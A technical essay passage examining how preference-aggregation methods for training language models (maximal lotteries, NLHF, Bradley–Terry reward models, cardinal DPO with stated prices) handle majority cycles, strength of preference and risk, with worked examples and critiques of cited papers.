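A maximal lottery is the group's version of an unbeaten option, a lottery that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Brandl and Brandt illustrate it with 100 delegates who must divide a national budget and have four proposals, A to D. The delegates rank the proposals as follows:

| Delegates | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C | D |
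| 20 | B | A | C | D |
| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, a margin of 40. B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45, a margin of 10. Whichever of the three proposals the delegates adopt, a majority would prefer another.

Suppose the group mixes A, B and C with weights a, b and c. For the mixture to tie with each of them, the expected margins must be zero:

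- Against A: 10c − 40b = 0.
- Against B: 40a − 10c = 0.
- Against C: 10b − 10a = 0.

So a and b are equal and c is four times as large, which gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. We also have to check the fourth proposal, D. A and C each beat D by 80, while B loses to it by 10, so the mixture beats D by 80/6 − 10/6 + 160/3 = 65. D therefore gets no weight, and withdrawing it would not change the mixture.

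In this example, the delegates can divide the money in these proportions instead of drawing lots. The result is 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that treating a budget like a lottery rules out some ordinary preferences, such as valuing each extra billion for health less than the last.

C gets the largest share even though a majority prefers B to it, because B loses so heavily to A. The budget depends on the sizes of the margins, which reflect how many delegates hold each preference but not how strongly they hold it. If the 30 delegates who prefer B to A thought A would ruin the country, the margin would still be 40 and the budget would be the same.

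### Rules that output lotteries

Choosing a lottery is different from representing people's preferences between lotteries. Brandt and colleagues study rules that take everyone's ranking of sure alternatives and return a lottery. One such rule chooses a maximal lottery. Another, random dictatorship, draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. We can run either rule without knowing how the voters feel about risk. We need an assumption about risk only when we ask whether the voters would like the lottery they get.

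Suppose three people rank the alternatives a, b and c in the orders abc, bac and cab. Random dictatorship gives each alternative a one-third chance. Majorities prefer a to both b and c, so the maximal lottery is a for sure. If the voters have PC preferences, the first prefers a for sure to the random draw and the other two are indifferent, so a for sure looks like an improvement. But suppose the second and third voters each value their favourite at 1, a at 0.1 and their least favourite at 0. Both then much prefer the draw, which has an expected utility of about 0.37 for each of them, to a, which is worth only 0.1.

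Brandl and Brandt's guarantee of unanimity has the same limit, since it applies only to the PC preferences that the theorem assigns to people. If everyone in a group is like Maya, they all reject the lottery with a 51% chance of good and a 49% chance of disaster, but the group preference calculated from majority margins favours it. The group preference then violates unanimity about lotteries, as averaging Bradley–Terry rewards did in the previous section.

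Some properties of maximal lotteries don't depend on voters' attitudes to risk. For instance, if one alternative beats every other by a majority, the rule always selects it with certainty. Another such property is a weakness, which is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. Brandt and colleagues describe five voters, of whom two rank the alternatives abc, two bca and one cab. The maximal lottery gives a 60% chance of a and a 20% chance each of b and c. If one of the bca voters reports cab instead, c gets 60% and the others 20% each. This moves 40 percentage points from that voter's worst alternative to their second-best, so they benefit whatever their attitude to risk.

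Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to lie, but it sometimes chooses a lottery that could be improved for some voters without making any worse off, judged by their PC preferences. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more alternatives, the same is true of any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike and gives voters with PC preferences no reason to lie.

### Training a policy to win comparisons

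Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies majority margins to language models. The computer scientist Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed it in 2023. Instead of giving each response a score, it uses a model of how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Halpern and colleagues define the win rate of a policy π against a rival π′ on a prompt x as

Pₓ(π beats π′) = E[Pₓ(y preferred to y′)],

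where y is a response drawn from π and y′ is one drawn from π′. Averaging over prompts gives an overall win rate P(π beats π′). NLHF looks for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest rival:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

For a single prompt with a finite set of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery over those responses, because a win rate above one half is equivalent to a positive expected margin. Language models have too many possible responses for developers to compute this directly, so they approximate it by training the model against versions of itself. They usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in RLHF, so the result is not exactly a maximal lottery.

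NLHF is also insensitive to severity, because it counts only which answer wins a comparison, not by how much. An assistant that gave disastrous answers 49% of the time and good ones otherwise would beat assistant A, which always gives mediocre ones. This problem would disappear if the model could always produce the good answer, because NLHF would train it to do so. But a model often can't identify which of its confident answers are wrong. If it has to choose between answering cautiously and answering confidently, and annotators compare the results, NLHF favors answering confidently whenever that gives the better result more than half the time.

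Annotators can vote against an answer they notice is risky, so the severity of a risk can matter if it changes votes. But a vote against an answer counts the same whether the danger is mild or fatal. Risk-sensitive versions of NLHF try to address this by changing the objective.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend replacing RLHF with maximal lotteries. They prove that NLHF finds a maximal lottery even when some annotators are indifferent between responses, as long as those annotators choose at random. They also ran three tests in which they asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for its favourite colour.

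The voters in these tests were synthetic. In the first test, two fifths of them ranked the colours red, green, blue, from best to worst, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. A majority therefore preferred blue to each of the other colours. But if a colour gets one win each time a voter ranks it above another colour, then for every five voters red gets seven wins, blue six and green two. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, and the one trained by self-play almost always answered blue.

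The second test removed green from the options. The RLHF model now answered blue, so removing a colour that nobody ranked first had changed its choice between the other two. The self-play model answered blue with and without green. In the third test, the voters' preferences formed a majority cycle. Self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF chose green, which was no better supported than the others.

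The tests confirm that the two methods behave as the theory predicts when there are three possible answers. They don't show that people would be happier with the self-play model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave that model the exact share of voters in the data who preferred each colour to each of the others, so it didn't have to learn a preference model that could be wrong. Both methods also ran without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and choosing a colour involves no risk.

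Even in the first test, blue is not obviously the better answer. If the voters who prefer blue would be nearly as happy with red, while the others can't stand blue, red gives the greater total benefit. The comparison data are the same whether or not the voters' preferences differ in strength this way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat majority rule as a property that an alignment method should have, but a reader who cares about strength of preference may disagree.

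They also describe maximal lotteries as the only method that satisfies Arrow's conditions in a probabilistic setting. Their summary of the theorem lists continuity, convexity, symmetry and "other technical assumptions". But by Brandl and Brandt's first theorem, maximal lotteries satisfy Arrow's conditions only if everyone has PC preferences. That seems to me too strong an assumption about people to call technical.

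### How strong is the case for majority margins?

The best argument for maximal lotteries is how they handle majority cycles. In a cycle, whichever option wins, a majority prefers another, and an accident of training can decide the winner, as it did with green. Mixing the options avoids this arbitrariness. With maximal lotteries, combining two groups that separately arrive at the same lottery also doesn't change the result, and neither does adding an exact copy of an existing option.

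Halpern and colleagues report that adding a near copy of a response can change a maximal lottery even when the difference between the original and the copy is arbitrarily small. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer response X to response Y, so the maximal lottery always picks X. We then add X′, a slight rewording of X. Forty-nine people rank the responses X′, X, Y, another 49 rank them Y, X′, X, and the last two rank them X, Y, X′. X still beats Y by 51 to 49, but Y beats X′ by 51 to 49, and X′ beats X by 98 to 2. The maximal lottery now gives Y a probability of 96% and the other two 2% each. Y's probability rises from zero because nearly everyone slightly prefers X′ to X, and this slight preference counts as much as any other. Language models often produce near copies, so this could be a problem in practice.

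The next section discusses a bound on how much average welfare NLHF can lose. That bound depends on assumptions about how people make noisy choices, not on PC preferences.

A further defence is that people really do have PC preferences. Brandl and Brandt cite Butler and Pogrebna's experiment as significant evidence for this. Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between pairs of money lotteries designed to produce cycles. There were 11 sets of three lotteries, and each student made every choice twice. In one set, the lotteries gave these sums in pounds, each with probability 1/3:

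- X: 15, 15 or 3.
- Y: 10, 10 or 10.
- Z: 27, 5 or 5.

Someone with PC preferences picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students made circular choices, but all in the opposite direction, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Twenty-six gave this opposite cycle both times.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to separate people's real preferences from their errors. He estimates that 51% of the students really had the opposite cycle in this set, and 34% and 38% in two others. The strongest evidence for the PC cycle in any set was that 7 of the 100 students gave it twice. Students with PC preferences should have shown the same cycle in most of the other sets. Birnbaum concludes that the data contradict both transitive theories and PC preferences as descriptions of how people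 choose.

In his reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) welcomes the reanalysis as support for the original finding that preferences can cycle in predictable ways, and explains that he and Pogrebna had been agnostic about the direction of the cycles. That seems fair, since they warned in their paper that two opposing tendencies might be at work and allowed that very few people may care only about the probable winner. So the experiment supports giving up transitivity, but not adopting PC preferences in particular.

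Brandl and Brandt also mention evidence, collected by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, that people's indifference lines are not parallel but converge in the way PC preferences predict. This counts against expected utility, but lines can converge without all meeting at the exact point that PC preferences require. The opposite cycle is harder to reconcile with PC preferences. Regret theory predicts that cycle and gives large differences between outcomes disproportionate weight, whereas PC preferences ignore the size of differences.

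## What does a reward model learn from pooled pairwise judgements?

The reward model in RLHF gives every response a number. Even with unlimited data, the order of these rewards depends only on how often each response wins, and the gaps between them depend on how often people disagree. The rewards therefore don't measure how much the disagreement matters to people, even though the numerical gaps make RLHF look more informative than NLHF.

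### Why rewards follow the Borda score

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an idealised case with one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any number. Let P(y, z) be the share of judgements between y and z that favour y. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution D. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing r to minimise the loss

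−E[P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function and the average runs over pairs from D.

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one reward leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)],

where the average now runs over z alone. Setting this to zero gives

E[P(y, z)] = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is y's Borda score, which is its actual win rate against a random rival. The right side is the win rate the fitted model predicts. The prediction comes from the same formula for every response and rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

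The last step of RLHF therefore favours responses with higher Borda scores. This gives responses that most people find acceptable an advantage over responses that some people love and others hate.

A response's Borda score also depends on which other responses it is compared with. In the previous section's colour tests, two fifths of the voters ranked the colours red, green, blue and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. If green makes up a share g of the responses in the comparisons, red's Borda score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1. Red gets the higher reward if g is above a fifth, and blue does if g is below it. The developer therefore determines which of the two wins by choosing how often to show green.

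Paraphrases of one answer can have the same effect, since twenty versions of "green" take up more of the comparisons than one. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that changes the loss function to give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. A developer who uses it has to choose a measure of similarity. The correction makes the ranking more stable but adds no information about strength of preference.

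### When each pair has only one label

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. P(y, z) is then always 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by this share is called the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both other colours, so it ranks first no matter how often green appears.

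Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so the reward gaps mean even less. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that if every label for a pair favours the same response, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so no finite gap fits best. The gap in a real model then depends on when training stops, or on any penalty the developer puts on large rewards.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF against the objection that it can rank a response first even though a majority prefers another, as with red and blue. They argue that in practice at most one annotator usually labels each pair, and prove that the reward model then gives its highest score to any response that beats all the others, and follows the majority ranking if there is one. If several annotators label a pair, taking a majority vote first restores both properties.

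But when only one annotator labels a pair, the "majority" is that annotator. If 60% of people prefer y to z, there is a 40% chance that the only label favours z, and the guarantee then applies to the response most people like less. Real reward models also give similar scores to similar responses, which in effect pools the labels of similar pairs, so the frequencies are likely to matter again. I think the defence explains why RLHF can fit its own data well, but it doesn't show that the result matches what most people want. Even a perfect match with the majority would not show how strongly people hold their preferences.

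### Where the gaps between rewards come from

For two responses on their own, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the win rate p:

r(y) − r(z) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If y beats z in 73% of comparisons, the reward gap between them is 1, whether the split comes from noise or from real differences in values. Everyone might slightly prefer y and answer a little inconsistently, or 73% of people might always choose y and the other 27% always choose z.

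The gap can even have the wrong sign. Suppose each person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that their utilities determine how consistently they choose. Now compare two populations:

- In the first, everyone favours y by 0.87. The win rate is σ(0.87), or about 70.5%.
- In the second, 80% of people favour y by 2 and 20% oppose it by 10. The win rate is 0.8 × σ(2) + 0.2 × σ(−10) = 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.00005, which is also about 70.5%.

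The fitted reward gap is 0.87 in both populations. The average utility gap is also 0.87 in the first population, but in the second it is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. Training a policy on these rewards would therefore push it towards the response with the lower average utility for the second population.

This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so someone who already rejects y almost every time can hardly reject it more often. If the opponents in the second population disliked y by only 2, the win rate would be 72.8% and the average gap would be +1.2. Raising their dislike from 2 to 10 lowers the win rate by just over two percentage points. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no visible effect on the win rate, although the average gap falls to −198.4.

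Adding more annotators doesn't solve this problem. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that one comparison from each of many annotators reveals the average win probability but not the average difference in utility. Several answers from the same person can help, as a later section discusses.

Halpern and colleagues note that the same thing can happen with any link function, not just the logistic curve, unless it is a straight line. A link function turns a utility gap into a choice probability. If it is a straight line, the average probability depends only on the average gap, but if it bends, two populations can have the same average probability and different average gaps. In the extreme case where people never make mistakes, the function is a step, and a mild preference produces the same choices as an intense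 one. A win rate of 50% can then mean that everyone is indifferent and picks at random, or that half the population detests one answer and the other half detests the other.

Aouad and colleagues calculate how much influence each person has on the pooled fit, assuming that utilities are weighted sums of a response's features and that the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs, where p is the chance that this person chooses a given response. p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% likely to choose one of the responses. Someone with stronger preferences therefore has larger utilities but a smaller weight, so their total influence levels off instead of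 continuing to grow.

With three or more responses, the rewards may not reproduce the win rates. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a population in which two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Matching each win rate requires a reward gap of 0.69, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so no set of rewards fits. A reward model that can tell more responses apart encounters more of these cycles. In their experiments, which included three sets of real preference data, the models often fitted best with an intermediate number of features.

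### How much average utility can be lost

If comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility, a method might still come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = (highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the trained policy).

They take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people could get three times as much utility on average. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, and each person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The number η, which is the same for everyone, says how reliably people choose the response they like better. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but here β already stands for the setting that controls drift in RLHF.)

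With η = 5, a person chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If the responses are only 0.2 apart, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that more reliable choices reveal less about intensity, because mistakes distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

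If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.00 for η = 10. The proof uses a population whose pairwise judgements don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. For example, with η = 5 and a large number of responses, about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every response then beats every other exactly half the time, so a method can only guess which one is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5.

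The table below gives approximate bounds for large η. The last column covers training that limits how far the policy can drift from the original model, which developers usually do.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |
| NLHF | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF | between η and η²/4 | can grow exponentially with η |

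NLHF therefore has the best guarantee possible with this kind of data. The proof compares two slopes of the logistic curve. Its slope at zero is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and η is s = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, which is smaller because the curve flattens. Write W(π) for the average utility of a policy π. Gölz and colleagues show that the win rate of π against π′ is at most

1/2 + η · (W(π)/4 − s · W(π′)).

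The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the one with the highest average utility. W(NLHF)/4 is therefore at least s times that highest utility, so the distortion is at most 1/(4s), which equals the lower bound above. The proof of the upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit uses two steps of this kind, so that bound is the square of the NLHF bound.

RLHF can do much worse with a drift limit because the reward model may score responses mainly from comparisons with a response that the policy rarely produces. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with η = 10, almost everyone values response A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one person in a thousand values B at 1 and the other two at 0. B beats C about 10 times in 10,000, mainly because of this minority, and A beats C about 6 times in 10,000. If C is thousands of times as common in the data as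 A or B, B gets a higher reward than A. Suppose the original model almost never produces C, and the drift limit stops the policy from producing it much more often. Training then pushes the policy towards B, although A's average utility is about a hundred times B's.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al.) shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the responses in the data and those the original model produces. If the two distributions are the same and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to η, as NLHF's does. A developer can make the distributions match by collecting comparisons of responses sampled from the model about to be trained, but not by reusing comparisons of another model's answers. This seems to me a good reason not to apply the exponential result to RLHF in general.

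The guarantees also cover only the average over the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that learns a separate distribution of responses for each group, even if the groups overlap, and gives each group the same guarantee. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

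More importantly for choices between lotteries, welfare in all these results is the expected utility of a policy's responses, so the bounds offer no protection to someone who cares about the worst 5% of cases or makes the Allais choices. The bounds are also loose. Suppose everyone agrees that one answer is worth 1 and another is a disaster worth 0. A policy that gives each half the time has half the welfare of the best policy, a ratio of 2, which is within a guarantee of 2.53. The guarantee therefore doesn't exclude such a policy, though I'm not claiming that NLHF would produce one.

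The ratio also depends on the zero of the utility scale, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves arbitrary. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special response would leave everyone's preferences unchanged but shrink the ratio from about 2.5 to 1.1. The bounds therefore assume that the zero is meaningful, and that people's utilities are comparable, which Harsanyi's theorem does not establish.

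### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model that can give each response any score never reverses a unanimous preference between two responses, provided each annotator has a consistent ranking. Real reward models calculate scores from the responses' features, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model whose reward is a weighted sum of features can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. The result applies to the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods.

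Their example is easier to follow if we imagine that the features are detail and politeness. Sixty percent of annotators value both equally. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about politeness. There are three answers:

- X has 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness.
- Y has 1 unit of each.
- Z has none of either.

The larger group ranks them X, Y, Z and the smaller group ranks them Z, Y, X. In the pooled judgements, X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each by 60% to 40%, so the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. Going from Y to X adds a unit of detail, while going from Z to Y adds a unit of detail and a unit of politeness. The two steps can add the same reward only if politeness has zero weight.

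Suppose we now add a near copy of each answer, and the copy of Z is very slightly less detailed and slightly more polite than Z. Both groups prefer this copy to Z, the larger group because it is more polite and the smaller group because it is briefer. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy below Z.

More flexible models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that it can also occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They explain that when annotators disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss, which limits the gaps the model can assign. Minimizing the loss favors common comparisons and large differences in features, so the model can reverse a rare comparison between options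 with similar features, even if every annotator agrees about it.

Large groups of annotators rarely agree about everything, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. The theorems show that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. In the constructions behind these theorems, the two responses are nearly identical, so a single reversal may do little harm.

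Two partial remedies improve the order of the rewards without measuring the strength of anyone's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under certain assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences are all the same size, although the models can still go against majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the usual fit.

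### Can a different loss function recover strength?

The usual loss function penalises a reward model more for confident mistakes than for narrow ones. Aouad and colleagues instead propose the sign estimator, which counts only how often the rewards rank a pair opposite to the annotator's choice. It therefore favours rewards that agree with the majority on each pair. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the order of average utilities.

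Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. A language model played each one using a real person's answers to a long survey, and judged 43,834 pairs of responses in total. The researchers then compared each feature's true average utility with the estimates from the usual loss and the new one. The angle between the true and estimated directions fell from 63° with the usual loss to 41° with the new one. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violation of it.

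The sign estimator would still fail in the second of the two populations above. The average gap there is −0.4, with 80% of people 2.4 above it and 20% of them 9.6 below. The majority prefers y, so the estimator picks y, even though the average gap is negative. A small group with a severe objection creates the kind of asymmetry that the method assumes is absent, and strength of preference matters most in such cases. Even where the assumption holds, the method generally recovers only an order, as noted earlier.

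An and colleagues design loss functions that imitate other voting rules, so a developer can choose a rule instead of getting the Borda rule by default. One is a smooth version of the Copeland rule. Another imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements. But both rules produce rankings and ignore the strength of preferences. In the Copeland version, a penalty on large gaps between rewards keeps the rewards finite. The gaps grow without limit as the developer reduces that penalty, so their size reflects a training setting as well as people's judgements.

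Distributional preference learning, which a later section covers, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. But no loss function can distinguish the two populations when each person makes only one comparison, because both populations then produce the same data. To tell them apart, any method needs more information or an assumption that rules one of them out.

How long annotators take to choose is an extra source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger, so strong preferences produce quick answers. The paper shows that under this model, choices and response times together give a consistent estimate of a population's average preference, even if the annotators are anonymous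 and disagree. In the second population, the 20% who strongly oppose y would stand out by how quickly they reject it.

*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to learn the strength of preferences. In its tests, the estimated differences in utility matched the true ones more closely than the Bradley–Terry model's did, and it predicted people's choices more accurately.

Unlike the voting rules, these methods aim to measure strength of preference, but their success depends on whether response speed reflects that strength. With long written answers, speed may depend more on the length of the text, how fast the annotator reads, or how easy the two answers are to compare. The last of these is the same problem as in Savage's example of the pony and bicycles. Strength of preference also doesn't determine which risks a person would take, so researchers would have to check response times against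 choices between lotteries before using them to predict such choices.

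## Can comparisons of single responses identify the better model?

Annotators usually compare single responses, but a developer trains and releases a model. A model gives a distribution over responses for every prompt, so a preference between two models is a preference between two families of distributions. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons of single responses can't always determine that preference, even with unlimited, error-free data. Their theorem concerns the preference of one developer, so the problem would remain even if all annotators agreed.

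### Why winning more prompts isn't enough

Two models that differ on two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose one prompt is a question about the dose of a medicine and the other is a request for a cover letter. The first model gives the right dose and a clumsy letter, while the second gives a dangerous dose and an elegant letter.

Suppose one developer runs a health service and values the right dose at 100 and the elegant letter at 0.2. Another runs a writing tool whose users rarely ask about medicines. Allowing for how often each prompt occurs, this developer values the right dose at 0.1 and the elegant letter at 5. Both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the elegant letter to the clumsy one, so their comparisons of responses are identical. A training method that uses only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the worse model.

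The theorem depends on which models are available. Comparisons would be enough to find the best model if one available model gave both the right dose and the elegant letter, or if one model won on every prompt. But training often improves some responses at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out prompts while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the prompts.

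We can't reliably infer the missing weights from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose accurate health information over dangerous advice, and a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

Repeating a comparison with the same person can help if people choose as that model assumes. Aiyer and Shao study how many repeats a developer needs to rank models by average utility. In the previous section, response y won about 70.5% of single comparisons in each of two populations, one mildly in favour of it and the other with a minority strongly opposed. If everyone answers twice, about 50% of the first population choose y both times, compared with 62% of the second, so repeating the comparison distinguishes the populations. But the strong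 opponents choose y about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few repeats can't show whether their utility gap is 10 or 1,000.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If w is the price of moving from y to y′ on prompt x, the developer chooses rewards that minimise

Σ (r(x,y′) − r(x,y) − w)².

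A price of $5 therefore sets a target reward gap of 5. The developer then trains the policy to maximise average reward, as in RLHF. With prices of $100 for the right dose and $0.20 for the better letter, the health service gets the first model.

They prove that this method finds the developer's most preferred model in any feasible set, given enough data. If the developer's preferences over models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they follow a sum of the form

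Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x,y).

Accurate prices determine the difference in r between any two responses to the same prompt. They therefore determine r up to a constant for each prompt, and these constants don't affect the ranking of models.

The theorem assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning each extra dollar is worth the same. This is doubtful for disasters, because nobody can pay more than they own to prevent one. The assumption also rules out a dislike of risk that doesn't show up in prices. Suppose Maya would pay $10 to move from disaster to the middling outcome and another $10 to move from there to the good one. Those prices place the middling outcome halfway between the other two, so the method would choose the 80/20 lottery, which Maya would refuse, as with Maya's earlier direct answer of "halfway".

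The data must also cover every prompt and every pair of responses. A real reward model must estimate most of these values from similar cases.

The third assumption is the independence axiom, which implies that an improvement on one prompt has the same value whatever the model does elsewhere. Consider a developer who judges a model by the worst 5% of its responses, with a utility of 1 for a good response and 0 for a disaster. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts. If the model fails on ten of them, fixing one failure has no value to this developer, because the worst five responses are still disasters. If the model fails on three, fixing one raises the average of the worst five from 0.4 to 0.6. The value of the improvement therefore depends on how many other prompts the model fails on, so no fixed value can represent it. Fixed values can make a disaster count heavily in an average, but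 they can't represent an aversion to a bad tail.

Pooling prices from several annotators adds another difficulty. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying r by a constant changes no ranking. That is true of one person's rewards, but when several people's prices go into one model, each person's scale acts as a weight, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, because it concerns only the developer's preference.

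### What the experiments with prices found

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 price judgements on pairs of chatbot responses from existing datasets. The five annotators were undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and they reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. They never paid the prices they stated, and some valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. Only one annotator priced each pair in the training data. In a small separate check, annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

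Some of the prices make intuitive sense. One annotator valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was just "#NAME?", apparently a spreadsheet error. A slightly more informative answer about the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than the alternative. On held-out pairs, a model trained on prices predicted the prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the prices contain a pattern a model can learn. However, the model trained on prices had the advantage of being trained on the same quantity it was tested on.

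In Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, annotators compared and priced the responses of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used DPO and cardinal DPO, a version trained on the prices, to decide which model should get more weight. Cardinal DPO favoured the model the annotator preferred overall in 90.27% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.29%.

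The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 91.67% of them and ordinary DPO in 33.33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent, so only cardinal DPO was right in 32 cases, only ordinary DPO in 4, and both in 12.

This is the best evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts. But the annotators who chose between the models had also priced the responses, so they may have reached their overall choice by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs and expanded this one after promising early results, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated. And with three known responses from each model, the annotators didn't have to judge any risk.

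In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels instead of a human. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, either on the exact gap between two responses' rewards or only on which response had the higher reward. Training on the gaps produced a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. The result shows how useful strength of preference can be when the labels contain no error, but the prices people give are much less precise.

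The third experiment trained the same model on the human data. The first five rows below show the share of held-out pairs that each method ranked the same way as the annotator, and the last row shows the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
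| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, rated importance and separated substance from style. As the theory predicts, cardinal DPO does better than ordinary DPO on serious errors and worse on style. Weighting by price favours the method trained on prices, so the importance ratings are a fairer test. On those ratings, cardinal DPO gains only three percentage points. Its loss on style is larger, but both style figures are multiples of one ninth, which suggests there may have been very few style pairs. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won about 55% more often than ordinary DPO, but both models lost more than 94% of the time.

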